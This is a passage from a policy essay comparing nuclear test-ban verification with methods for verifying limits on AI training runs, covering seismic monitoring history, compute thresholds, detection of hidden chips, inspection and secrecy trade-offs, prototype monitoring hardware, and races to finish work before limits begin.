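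On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said that a seismic station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at 09:18 GMT, and that he saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion (AFP, *US backs low-yield nuclear tests after China charges*, 2026). Floyd (2026) then confirmed that the network had recorded two very small, unexplained events at that time, and put them far below the 500-tonne level. Floyd's two statements are consistent, because the network had detected something that its analysts could not identify.

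Independent experts could not settle the matter either. Ben Dando, of the Norwegian monitoring organisation NORSAR, said in *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (Brumfiel, 2026) that the ratios between the waves fitted an explosion. But the signal was weak and came from a single station, so he thought it could still have been a natural event. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026) notes that both events the CTBTO located were more than 100 kilometres from the old Chinese test site. In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, Rodgers and Bermudez compared images of one part of the site from March 2020 with images taken three days after the alleged test. They found no significant change, but the site is large and a test in a tunnel might not leave visible marks.

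If the event was a nuclear test, nobody outside China knows its yield. *Two Nuclear Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Kimball, 2026) reports that American officials put it at 10 tons. Dando estimated perhaps tens of tons if the explosion was not muffled, and hundreds of tons or even a kiloton if it was.

China's ambassador to the conference, Shen Jian, called the accusation unfounded and a pretext for the United States to resume its own tests, Newsday reported. Yeaw complained that China had refused to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nor as the United States allows near its Nevada site. Such stations would have helped clear China if it was innocent, but governments often refuse access to military sites for reasons other than hiding a violation.

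The public evidence does not justify Yeaw's confidence, though it does not clear China either. American officials may have secret intelligence that supports the claim, but Yeaw would not say whether they do. He also cited Chinese and Russian conduct as the standard for an American return to testing on an "equal basis", so uncertainty about small tests can weaken the moratorium even if nobody has cheated.

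Governments could reduce the uncertainty without waiting for the treaty. Kimball recalls that in 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the American nuclear weapons agency, suggested that the United States, Russia and China observe each other's subcritical experiments with radiation detectors. Rodgers and Bermudez propose visits to one another's test sites. If Washington insists on testing, they would prefer an agreement allowing monitored tests below perhaps 500 tons. That limit would match what the network can identify, but it would give up the clear line of zero yield. Meanwhile, in September 2026 the United States set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to improve its ability to detect muffled blasts, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026).

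### Three inspections or seven

No monitoring system removes all doubt, so governments have to decide how much they will tolerate. They faced this choice in early 1963, when seismologists often could not tell a small underground test from an earthquake. Inspectors could visit the site of a suspicious event, but the Soviet Union saw such visits as an opportunity for spying. Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and neither came from a technical expert, as Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative*.

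A calculation with invented numbers shows why experts could not have settled how many inspections were enough. Suppose that 50 events a year on Soviet territory remained unidentified, that six of them were secret tests, and that inspectors chose sites at random. Inspectors would have about a 32 per cent chance of catching at least one test with three visits, and about 62 per cent with seven. Seismologists can improve such estimates, but they cannot say whether a 32 per cent risk of exposure would have deterred Moscow, or whether the Senate should have accepted a 38 per cent chance of missing all six tests with seven visits.

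Daley draws on the work of Nancy Gallagher, who has written a history of the politics of nuclear verification. Instruments have limits and evasion has drawbacks, so technical evidence narrows the range of reasonable positions. Politicians choose within that range, and some use genuine uncertainty for their own ends. Decoupling was possible, but opponents of a test ban assumed the conditions that made it easiest, while supporters stressed how hard it was and the consequences of getting caught.

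The two sides never agreed on the number of inspections, and the 1963 treaty did not ban underground tests. They also disagreed on other points, so a compromise on five inspections might not have saved the full ban. Still, the result was poor for anyone worried about Soviet weapons. The Americans had feared that the Soviet Union might carry out a few small tests in secret, and instead it tested underground openly for another 27 years.

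### What a training run reveals

A large training run lasts weeks or months, so observers have more time to notice it than they would an explosion. It also needs a great many chips, which few companies can make. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips.

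Sales records and company documents can therefore show who owns most chips, but not always where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Its catalogue of large data centres, which it checked against permits and satellite images, accounts for only 15 per cent of the chips. Epoch AI looked only for the largest sites, so a determined search would find more.

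Chips also need power. Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts day and night, whereas the demand of most commercial buildings rises and falls with the working day. Nearly all of the chips' electricity turns into heat, which a site of that size removes through cooling towers or large chiller plants that satellites can photograph. A data centre with 10,000 chips can fit into about 2,000 square metres, and cooling towers are unusual on a building that small. In the United States, 3 per cent of commercial buildings smaller than about 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 43 per cent of larger buildings.

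A training run leaves some traces that outsiders cannot observe from a distance. The chips have to exchange results constantly, which produces heavy network traffic inside the building. The engineers, builders and suppliers know something about what the site is for, and any of them might talk. Governments can encourage them to do so with money and legal protection. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) cites an American programme for reporting financial fraud, which paid three whistleblowers a total of 83 million dollars for exposing the misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch. An employee in a police state would take a much greater risk by reporting a training run.

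Training runs are harder to identify than sizeable nuclear tests. Earthquakes and mining blasts only partly resemble nuclear explosions, but a data centre that trains a forbidden model may look the same from outside as one that answers customers' questions. Even steady power demand is not conclusive, since the American government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines that have it too. Training runs are also harder to attribute. A state can hardly deny responsibility for a nuclear explosion under its own desert, whereas a developer may rent chips abroad, or several companies may each carry out part of a run.

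### How many chips a violation needs

The size of these traces depends on the compute threshold. A run of *C* FLOP on *N* chips, each performing *r* useful operations per second, takes *C* / (*N* × *r*) seconds. Assume that *r* is 4×10¹⁴, about 40 per cent of an H100's top speed, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data, and that each chip draws about 1 kilowatt, as Koopmanschap and Barten's figures imply.

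A thousand chips then perform 4×10¹⁷ useful operations a second and finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. They draw about 1 megawatt, and under 2 megawatts even with a generous allowance for cooling. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP on 100,000 chips would take about 290 days and draw roughly 100 megawatts.

A patient violator needs fewer chips. The table gives the number required to finish in 29 days and in a year:

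| Size of run (FLOP) | Chips for 29 days | Power | Chips for a year | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 1,000 | 1 MW | 80 | 0.08 MW |
| 10²⁵ | 10,000 | 10 MW | 800 | 0.8 MW |
| 10²⁶ | 100,000 | 100 MW | 8,000 | 8 MW |
| 10²⁷ | 1,000,000 | 1,000 MW | 80,000 | 80 MW |

Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need more power than that even if it took a year, while a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would need far less even if the developer finished it within a month. Whether satellites could detect a violation therefore depends on the compute threshold. Four of the published proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten list would ban runs above a threshold, which is 10²⁴ FLOP in one, 10²⁵ in another and 10²⁷ in the other two.

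The draft by Scher and colleagues sets the lowest of these limits, with a safety margin so wide that satellites could not detect violations. It would therefore require monitoring of every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, so that inspectors would not have to find most sites from outside. This could work only if owners declared their chips or somebody else knew where the chips were.

### Remote, inspection-based and hardware-based methods

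Wasil and colleagues describe ten methods of verification, which they group by what each requires from others:

| Group | Methods | Who has to cooperate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote | Satellite and aerial images, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence | Nobody in the suspected state's government | Can miss small or disguised sites |
| Inspection-based | Visits to data centres, chip factories and AI developers | The state under inspection | Intrusive |
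| Hardware-based | Chips that report their location or their use | Chip makers | Needs more development and protection against tampering |

Governments already use most of the remote methods for other purposes. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks states' declarations against satellite images, and economists have used electricity consumption to test Chinese growth figures. If observers can estimate a site's power, they can calculate roughly how much computing it could do. But they cannot tell what the computing is for, and Wasil and colleagues expect coarse measurements to reveal only large violations.

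Inspectors can learn much more. They can count chips, set up cameras and check the equipment for tampering, and MIRI's *Summary* of its work on verification says they could start almost immediately with existing technology. To find out whether chips are training a model, they could require the operator to keep logs and then repeat a sample of the logged work on computers that both sides trust. If the results differ, the logs are false. Inspectors could also look for departures from the patterns of power use and network traffic that go with permitted work. MIRI warns that it is difficult to make such indirect methods reliable against an operator who is trying to deceive inspectors, especially as developers get better at spreading training across several sites.

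Hardware could replace some of these visits. Under one proposal, trusted servers would send a message to a chip and measure how long the reply takes. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,500 kilometres away. Measurements from several servers narrow down the location. The method depends on the chip proving its identity with a secret key, and MIRI says current chips do not protect that key against a well-equipped attacker.

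For interim restraint, the most important difference is that remote methods can be used without an agreement, just as seismic stations can be used without a treaty in force. A government that halts large runs while its rival has promised little would have to rely mainly on what it can learn from outside, unless the rival volunteers more information. It could check a halt at 10²⁷ FLOP fairly well this way, but could hardly check one at 10²⁴ FLOP.

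### Why hidden chips are the weak point

To verify limits on AI training, inspectors have to keep monitored chips from being used to break the rules, make sure new chips go to monitored sites, and find the chips that are already elsewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten, who work at the Existential Risk Observatory, concluded that if a violation needed less compute, finding hidden chips would become unworkable first.

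Their reason is that inspectors already know about the other chips. They can watch monitored chips whatever the threshold is, and in the worst case they can switch off the whole site. They can track new chips from the factory because there are so few factories. But they have to find a hidden site from outward signs, which are harder to detect when the site is smaller. A site with 10,000 H100s needs unusual cooling equipment. One with 1,000 can use the kind of chillers found on hospitals and hotels, and one with 100 fits into a shipping container.

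The number of places to search also grows. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at 335 to 1,325 worldwide, and the number above 0.1 megawatts at 10,000 to 30,000. Millions of ordinary commercial customers use as much electricity as the smallest of these data centres.

The 10-megawatt figure is based on little evidence. It comes from one analysis by Joshua Clymer, whose software recognised every data centre above that size in a sample of satellite images. Only four were smaller, and the software missed them all. Intelligence agencies with better images and informants may do better, but the figure applies to sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think a state could perhaps conceal a site with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s, though the upper end would be difficult. A hundred thousand of these chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a month,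 so even a fairly high threshold would leave some doubt.

Tracking new chips would help by keeping the hidden stock from growing. Inspectors would have to search hard only at the start, and the chips they missed would gradually wear out. But as algorithms improved, the same hidden chips could train a more capable model each year. If governments lowered the threshold in response, they would have to look for smaller sites.

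The nuclear test ban has become easier to verify over time, because a 500-tonne explosion shakes the ground as hard today as it did in 1996, while the instruments and analysis have improved. By contrast, a compute threshold will probably become harder to verify unless governments also slow the progress of algorithms.

Koopmanschap and Barten also found that the eight proposals they compared focus more on misuse of monitored chips than on hidden chips. They do not conclude that most research should go into detecting hidden chips, since progress there may be harder. But if a halt starts before inspectors have any access, hidden chips are a problem from the first day.

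### Transparency and secrecy

Inspections would solve many of these problems if states accepted them. Daley summarises an explanation by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman of why states so often refuse. A state needs to see enough to judge whether its rival is complying, but that access may also reveal its rival's weaknesses, which it could exploit in a later crisis or war. If the rival cannot show that it is complying without exposing those weaknesses, it may prefer no agreement.

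This conflict between inspection and secrecy is mild for nuclear tests. A seismic station in a neighbouring country can detect the explosion but reveals little about the weapon's design. Biological weapons are at the other extreme, because the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a weapon, and an inspector who checks it may learn commercial secrets. Daley, chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, places AI computing between the two. A large cluster is easy to recognise as an industrial site, but its chips may serve customers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces at once. An inspector who asks how the operator uses them could learn how a company trains its best models and how much computing the state could mobilise in an emergency.

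Suppose a government needs at least an amount *m* of information before it will trust a limit, and its rival will reveal at most an amount *M*. They can agree only if *m* is no greater than *M*. Better monitoring lowers *m*, because an inspector with better tools can reach the same conclusion from less information. Daley argues that it may lower *M* too, because the tools that detect a forbidden run in a set of records can also extract other secrets from them, such as the timing of a laboratory's experiments. The rival also has to consider what future tools might extract from records that inspectors have kept. If *M* falls faster than *m*, better monitoring makes agreement harder.

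Daley thinks the fear of spying and the demand for proof can reinforce each other. A state that fears spying restricts access, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Opponents of the agreement on the other side cite that doubt to demand a higher standard of proof, as they did in the test-ban debate. Meeting that standard takes more intrusive monitoring, which increases the fear of spying.

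Daley proposes a partial remedy he calls filterability. Inspectors should learn whether a state is complying and as little else as possible, and the state should be able to check what they collected and kept. For example, a device might confirm that a cluster stayed below the threshold without disclosing the code or the data. Researchers have limited such leaks in a few narrow tasks, but Daley concedes that nobody has shown this can be done throughout a whole monitoring system against a hostile state.

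Seismologists greatly improved their ability to detect underground tests after 1963, mostly through better stations and analysis, which did not require the tester to open its laboratories. They needed less from the other side and learned few of its other secrets. Analysts can also draw conclusions about an AI programme from satellite images, power use and job advertisements, as Daley rightly says. Foreign governments can collect that information with or without an agreement, so a state gives away little more by signing one.

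How much inspectors need to know also depends on the rule. If an agreement required some chips to stay switched off, inspectors could confirm this by checking that the chips drew no power, and would learn little beyond their number and location. If the agreement let the same chips serve customers but not train models, as most proposals would, inspectors would have to find out what the chips were doing.

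Daley's warning therefore applies mainly to monitoring inside data centres and much less to monitoring from outside. A high threshold lets governments rely more on outside monitoring. A low threshold would in theory be safer, but it would require the kind of access inside data centres that states have been most reluctant to give.

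## Building verification before the agreement

Monitoring inside data centres would need equipment that engineers are still developing. Governments could wait for an agreement before finishing it, or have it ready by the time they want to negotiate. Scientists preparing for a nuclear test ban spent twenty years designing and trying out a seismic network, although no talks on a ban were under way for most of that time. The CTBT's signatories have since built their monitoring system on that work.

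### Three trials of a seismic network

Experts from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva in July 1958 to study how to detect violations of a test ban. The British delegation proposed 160 to 170 stations on land (Console, 2025, *The GSE Story*). Even with these stations, about 20 events a year the size of a 5-kiloton explosion would have gone unidentified by the Soviet estimate, and 100 by the American one. Nobody built the network. After another expert meeting in 1973, two Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, concluded that occasional meetings would produce nothing concrete and wanted a permanent group with a political mandate.

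The disarmament conference in Geneva created the Group of Scientific Experts on 22 July 1976. It asked the group to specify a worldwide network of seismic stations, the links to carry their data and the centres to analyse it. The United States and the Soviet Union sent experts, as did India, Pakistan and Egypt.

At first the technology allowed little. In early trials in 1978, analysts read the recordings by eye and sent the arrival times and strengths of the waves by telex, over lines that weather services used. Full recordings of the ground's movement would have told other analysts much more, but they were far too large to send routinely. The group went on to hold three large trials:

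| Trial | Countries | What the scientists tried | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 37 | Exchanging brief measurements | The group planned a trial with full recordings |
| April–June 1991 | 34 | Exchanging full recordings among four data centres | A single centre replaced the four |
| January 1995 – February 2000 | More than 50 | Running a prototype of the treaty's data centre | The treaty's own centre took over the software |

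The figure for 1984 comes from *Planning and Conducting an International Seismic Data Exchange Experiment*, by Romney, Huszar and colleagues, who worked at an American centre that analysed the data. In August 1986 the Soviet Union proposed exchanging full recordings, and the following year the group agreed to test this on a large scale.

The second trial ran for 42 days with 60 stations and data centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Washington. In its progress report to the Conference on Disarmament (1991), the group was pleased with the communications but listed many faults. About half the stations were in or near Europe, while Africa and South America had few. Roughly 20 per cent of the signal reports arrived late, and analysts could not match more than half of the reports to any event. All four centres reported only about 40 per cent of the events in the final bulletins. Fifteen years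 after it began, the group had also not yet studied how to use such data to tell explosions from earthquakes.

The third trial began a year into the CTBT negotiations. Its data centre in Arlington, Virginia, eventually received data from more than 200 facilities, including the other three types of station that the treaty uses. Scientists from many countries worked there, and many of them later staffed or advised the treaty's own system.

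Governments could take part in the trials without halting their nuclear tests. The United States was still testing weapons when it helped run the 1991 trial. The trials mainly used natural earthquakes, so nobody had to explode a bomb to test the network. AI developers could similarly host trials of monitoring equipment while continuing to train models.

### The network since 1996

Since 1997 the Preparatory Commission has been turning the design into a permanent system, certifying each station once it meets the treaty's technical standards. According to Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, the first to be certified was a Norwegian seismic array in 2000, and 303 of the 337 planned facilities had been certified by November 2021. Even Norway, one of the treaty's strongest supporters, did not have all six of its stations certified until 2013. The signatories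 pay for the commission's budget of about 130 million dollars a year, roughly in proportion to their United Nations contributions.

The network was useful long before it was complete. In 2006 it detected North Korea's first test, which was probably smaller than the 1 kiloton the network's planners had aimed to detect. It also detected the five later tests, and each time the commission reported the results to the signatories in a special session. Ringdal and colleagues count India's and Pakistan's 1998 tests as successes too, although seismologists found no clear signal from two very small devices that India said it exploded on 13 May.

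The commission's staff supply data, and each state judges for itself whether an event was a test. Norway's parliament, for example, said in 1999 that the country should act as if the treaty were in force, and the research institute NORSAR now keeps staff on duty around the clock to advise the Norwegian government.

Governments also have other reasons to pay for the network. It provided data on the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004 and the Fukushima accident of 2011. AI verification could have other uses too, such as proving to customers which model answered them. Those uses would help keep it funded during a long wait for a treaty.

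### Whether ready verification produced the treaty

The Center for Humane Technology, an American organisation concerned with the harms of digital technology, attributes much of the success of nuclear agreements to technology. It argues that rivals could not trust each other's promises until engineers had built ways to check them, and that the same is now true of AI.

The history of test bans does not fit this account well. The 1963 treaty had no verification system of its own, and the halts of 1991 and 1992 began without one. In 1984 the Group of Scientific Experts showed that dozens of countries could exchange seismic data, yet Reagan's officials kept arguing that nobody could adequately verify a ban. Negotiations on the CTBT began 18 years after the group first met. By then the politics had changed, because the Cold War had ended and Congress had forced a halt to American testing, but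 the network was still in faulty trials.

Political change also helped the scientists. The Soviet Union proposed exchanging full recordings the year after Gorbachev took power, and Ringdal and colleagues describe a new atmosphere in the group at that time.

Events since 1996 count even more strongly against the idea that verification was the main obstacle. The network has grown from a prototype to a nearly complete system, yet nine Annex 2 states still withhold ratification. At least seven of them had sent experts to the group: the United States, Russia (as the Soviet Union), China, India, Pakistan, Egypt and Iran. Years of joint technical work did not make their governments willing to be bound by the treaty.

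Verification still affected what governments could agree to, as the 1963 dispute over inspections showed. Reagan and Gorbachev had already decided to negotiate when, in 1988, American and Soviet scientists each measured an explosion at the other side's test site. These measurements helped negotiators write the new verification protocol that finally got the Threshold Test Ban Treaty through the Senate.

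The group's work probably helped most by speeding up the negotiations. Ringdal and colleagues write that the negotiators of 1994 to 1996 used a window of political opportunity and drew heavily on the group's results. The negotiators had a tested design and experienced experts from the first day. Without these, they might have spent years on the technical questions and missed the window. The US Senate's rejection of the treaty in 1999 shows how quickly support could fade. Saving time is a good reason to prepare verification early, though a weaker one than creating the will to agree would be.

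Specialists in AI verification disagree about whether the technology would persuade governments to slow AI development. nacicankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports on a workshop in Berkeley where about 40 people planned how to develop the technology but reached no consensus on this question. Some thought it would remove the most common argument for racing, which is that rivals cannot be trusted to stop. Others thought governments want faster AI and would not change course even if monitoring were possible.

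The second group seems closer to the nuclear record. An article in War on the Rocks, an online journal on defence, considers a deal in which the United States and China declare their large training runs to each other. The article assumes that both countries want to avoid surprises and that neither expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly. If either believed that a short lead would be decisive, better verification equipment would not make it want the deal.

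### The case for an incomplete first system

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) recommends that engineers develop affordable ways to check AI chips without exposing the operator's secrets. It also recommends that governments and others build an initial verification system, with legal powers to close its gaps quickly when the political will arises.

Baker's main evidence is that all the strongest nuclear verification systems followed weaker ones. International inspectors began with research reactors and only later covered all of a state's nuclear facilities. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before they accepted them for long-range missiles, where more was at stake. With a limited system, officials can gain experience, set precedents and learn whether fears about spying were justified.

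The weaker systems also failed. The International Atomic Energy Agency at first concentrated on facilities that states had declared, and it repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections, which shocked governments into strengthening the system considerably. In Baker's account, every weapons programme this system missed was either discovered or ended before it produced a weapon.

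An early system for verifying AI limits would probably make similar mistakes, and governments might have less time to correct them, because a secret weapons programme usually takes years, whereas a forbidden training run might take only weeks. An incomplete system is still better than none if governments know what it misses. But it would be dangerous to treat the absence of alarms at declared sites as proof that no hidden sites exist.

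### The Oxford design

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, examines how states could verify compliance with rules on computing in data centres. It concludes that states cannot do this today but could after about five years of serious effort.

Under the proposed verification scheme, states would install special-purpose hardware in data centres and create a separate data centre that both sides had inspected and trusted. In the version the Berkeley workshop favoured, an operator declares what its chips are doing, and devices outside the chips record evidence of the work. The evidence goes to a secure cluster, which checks it against the declaration and can send very little information out. Because the devices are separate from the AI chips, neither side has to trust chips that the other side designed.

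Harack and colleagues deliberately assumed difficult conditions, in which developers could spread training over many small sites with little loss, algorithms would improve quickly, and armed forces and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work that a treaty might also cover. If the scheme works under those conditions, it should work under easier ones. But it is still a design, and states would have to build the trusted centre together, which makes it harder to prepare in advance than a device that one company can test on its own premises.

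### What engineers have tested

The most concrete result so far comes from Kimpson (2026), *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, which used a sensor coil to measure the current flowing into an AI chip. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours in which the chip was idle, training a model or running one, and taught a detection program to recognize the permitted work. He gave it no examples of training, so an inspector would not need to guess in advance how an operator might cheat.

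The program flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the short stretches of recording that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. It caught all 188 brief episodes of training hidden between permitted tasks, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

That false alarm rate is low for one chip, but 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to combine the signals or accept a less sensitive detector. The rate is also uncertain because it is estimated from a single alarm. Kimpson found a more serious weakness in the reference recording. If the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors are recording the permitted work, the program may learn to treat training as normal and then fail to detect it, with no sign of a fault. Inspectors would have to control that recording closely.

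Other researchers are working on cryptographic proofs. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a prototype that lets a company prove that a particular model produced a particular response. The company first commits to a model, and outsiders can then check the proof for each response. Anthropic, which has pledged to help build verification systems, says that such proofs could help check compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. But a proof about one response doesn't show what the company's other chips are doing.

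Two firms are testing equipment on server racks. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes the company's pilot on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, in which devices copy the network traffic so that a checker can rerun some of the work. Lucid Computing runs a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the verification methods. The team controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes. This independence matters because, unlike an earthquake, a government that had decided to cheat on a training limit would try to avoid detection.

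| Method | State of the work in late 2026 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing a chip's electric current | Demonstrated in an experiment | Large sites and corrupted reference recordings |
| Proving which model gave a response | Working prototype | Does not cover undeclared computing |
| Copying network traffic and repeating the work | Pilot on one rack | Use across a whole data centre |
| A data centre that both sides trust | Design | States have to build it together |

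Most of this work concerns inference, because that is easier to check than training. If inspectors could confirm that monitored chips run only permitted models, they could verify a complete halt to training at those sites. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, accepts that this would be useful but warns against relying on it alone. Checking that a training run stays below a compute threshold is harder but would allow smaller runs to continue.

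The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues allows such runs, so it would eventually need the harder kind of verification. A voluntary halt could begin with the easier kind if companies stopped all training at the monitored sites. That would be simple to check but much more expensive for the companies, and it would not stop permitted models from doing AI research.

### Who takes part and who pays

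The nuclear work had government support that AI verification lacks. By 1970 the United States had spent about $450 million on a research programme for detecting underground tests, according to Ringdal and colleagues. It also paid for the large array in Norway, mainly because the site was good for recording Soviet explosions. Other governments paid for their own stations and scientists in the trials. Interest in gathering intelligence therefore helped fund verification long before a treaty existed, and governments that want to know about each other's data centres have a similar interest today.

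Philanthropists, companies and some public funders now pay for AI verification, but nobody has published a reliable total. The Future of Life Institute started the Berkeley workshop, where participants complained of a shortage of money and skilled people. The field has grown since. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that more than 100 researchers and engineers attended a meeting in May, which Longview Philanthropy appears to have supported. But in August, Perrigo (2026), in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, still described a small group of engineers.

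The lack of Chinese participation is probably a more serious problem than the lack of money. The Berkeley workshop found almost nobody in mainland China working on verification for AI treaties. If only Americans designed the system, Beijing would have good reason to suspect that it contained hidden spying tools, and Washington would have the same reason to suspect a system designed only by the Chinese.

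*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western authors, made a start in November. It discusses three complementary approaches, which it calls oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. FlashProve would presumably count as proof-based, and Amodo's network devices as infrastructure-based. According to the paper, the mechanisms vary in maturity, and finding arrangements acceptable to both countries will take more research, testing and contact with public authorities. Another sign of Chinese interest is Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, which argues that developers can use cryptography to prove safety claims to outsiders without revealing a model's parameters or data.

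These researchers have no mandate from their governments. The Group of Scientific Experts had one from the start, which gave it a direct route to the diplomats who later negotiated the treaty. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. A joint technical group would be a modest request, since the nuclear group worked for years without requiring any government to stop testing.

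### Whether there is enough time

The seismologists needed twenty years to reach a treaty, and the Preparatory Commission needed roughly twenty-five more to certify 90 percent of the network. AI verification would be of little use if it took that long.

But much of the nuclear delay came from waiting for faster communications and for governments to want a treaty, rather than from the difficulty of the work. The group delivered its first report in March 1978, less than two years after it began, and had a prototype data centre running within a year of negotiations starting in January 1994. AI engineers already have fast networks and can test a detector whenever they want by running both permitted and forbidden work on their own chips.

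An AI agreement could also start with an adequate first version, as Baker recommends. What counts as adequate depends on the threshold, because a low threshold requires much more access to data centres. The task will also change while verification is being developed. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, then after the five years that Harack and colleagues think this development needs, a developer could stay within the original cap and match a run that would once have been 243 times larger.

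In the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, says that if governments halted AI training today, they would probably have to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites. Better verification tools would let the data centres reopen for permitted work. On this view, a halt is possible without verification technology, but the technology makes it much cheaper and therefore more likely.

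A company could start now by letting outside engineers install monitoring equipment on part of a working cluster while it continues to train models elsewhere. The company would risk little, and the engineers would learn how often their equipment fails in ordinary use before any government had to rely on it.

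## Racing before a limit takes effect

Even perfect monitoring would not stop developers from hurrying to finish their largest training runs before a limit applied. A run finished during the notice period, the time between a limit's announcement and its start date, breaks no rule. The case for interim restraint depends on the assumption that nobody gains much by racing to beat the limit. Nuclear history only partly supports this assumption, which looks weaker for AI.

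### Why a deadline brings activity forward

Suppose a laboratory wants to carry out a test worth 10 to it, and rushing would reduce that value to 7 through extra spending and mistakes. If no limit is expected, the laboratory does best to take its time and gain the full 10. If a ban starts next year, waiting brings nothing and rushing still brings 7, so the laboratory rushes even though the test is no more useful than before.

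The incentive to race is strongest when the gains outlast the limit. A state keeps what it learns from a nuclear test and a developer keeps the model it has trained, whereas a factory that expects a cap on its output gains only the extra goods it makes beforehand. A limit can also make a lead more valuable among close competitors. AI developers usually lose a lead within months, but a developer that is ahead when a limit starts may stay ahead for as long as the limit stops others from catching up.

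Racing before a limit takes effect differs from breakout, which means resuming a restrained activity, openly or in secret, after the restraint has begun. Monitors can expose a secret breakout, but racing during the notice period breaks no rule, so negotiators have to address it in the terms of the limit itself.

### The surges of 1958 and 1961–62

The yearly counts in the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* show two surges, one on each side of the first testing halt:

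| Year | United States | Soviet Union | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 32 | 16 | 7 |
| 1958 | 77 | 34 | 5 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1961 | 10 | 59 | 0 |
| 1962 | 96 | 79 | 2 |
| 1963 | 47 | 0 | 0 |

On 22 August 1958 Eisenhower offered to stop testing from 31 October. Six days later he approved an accelerated series in Nevada, where American laboratories carried out 36 tests in September and October. They exploded more devices in the ten weeks between the offer and the proposed halt than in all of 1957. The Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Operation Hardtack II* attributes the year's record total of 77 tests partly to the coming halt, which led the laboratories to rush as many types of device as possible to the test range, and partly to the momentum of the arms race. The arms race mattered too, since the year's other 41 tests alone would have set an American record.

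The deadline seems mostly to have shifted these tests earlier. The United States carried out 77 tests in the three years from 1958 to 1960, fewer than the 96 it would have carried out at the 1957 rate. The rush therefore offset much, but not all, of the reduction from the halt.

A deadline explains much less of the surge that followed. The Soviet Union broke out of the moratorium in 1961, setting off explosions totalling some 200 megatons in about two months. A 1977 State Department *Paper Prepared by the Special Coordination Committee Working Group on Nuclear Testing* calls these tests "an intensive, well-planned program". The American series of 1962 was mainly a reply, although the Nuclear Weapon Archive also links it to the prospect of a ban on atmospheric tests. The United States averaged 37 tests a year from 1958 to 1962, slightly more than in 1957, so the rush before the moratorium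 and the resumption after it offset the halt in the number of tests.

The atmospheric ban set off no final rush of tests between 5 August 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union signed it, and 10 October, when it entered into force. The Soviet Union did not test at all that year, and the U.S. Department of Energy's official list, *United States Nuclear Tests* (2015), shows no American atmospheric test in those two months. Both countries had just finished very large test series and could continue testing underground. Two months was also too little time to prepare much. A notice period is therefore fairly harmless when it is brief and the parties have little unfinished work.

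### Twenty-one months' notice

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty left far more time before its limit began. It was signed on 3 July 1974, but its 150-kiloton limit applied only from 31 March 1976, almost 21 months later.

The Americans had wanted this delay in order to test. A month before the summit, *National Security Decision Memorandum 256* (Kissinger, 1974) set out Nixon's decision to accept a ban on large tests if it started no earlier than 1 January 1976. Nixon also ordered a programme to complete "all essential testing" above 100 kilotons by that date. The Department of Defense and the Atomic Energy Commission (1974), which ran the tests, wanted the ban to start no earlier than July 1976, followed by a limited period in which each side could still carry out five tests a year above the threshold. They also opposed any moratorium before the treaty took effect.

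Kissinger settled the limit's start date with the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, the day before the signing. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Gromyko proposed 1 January 1976 and Kissinger called it impossible, although it was the earliest date Nixon had said he would accept. Gromyko then suggested 1 March, Kissinger countered with 15 April, and they agreed on 31 March.

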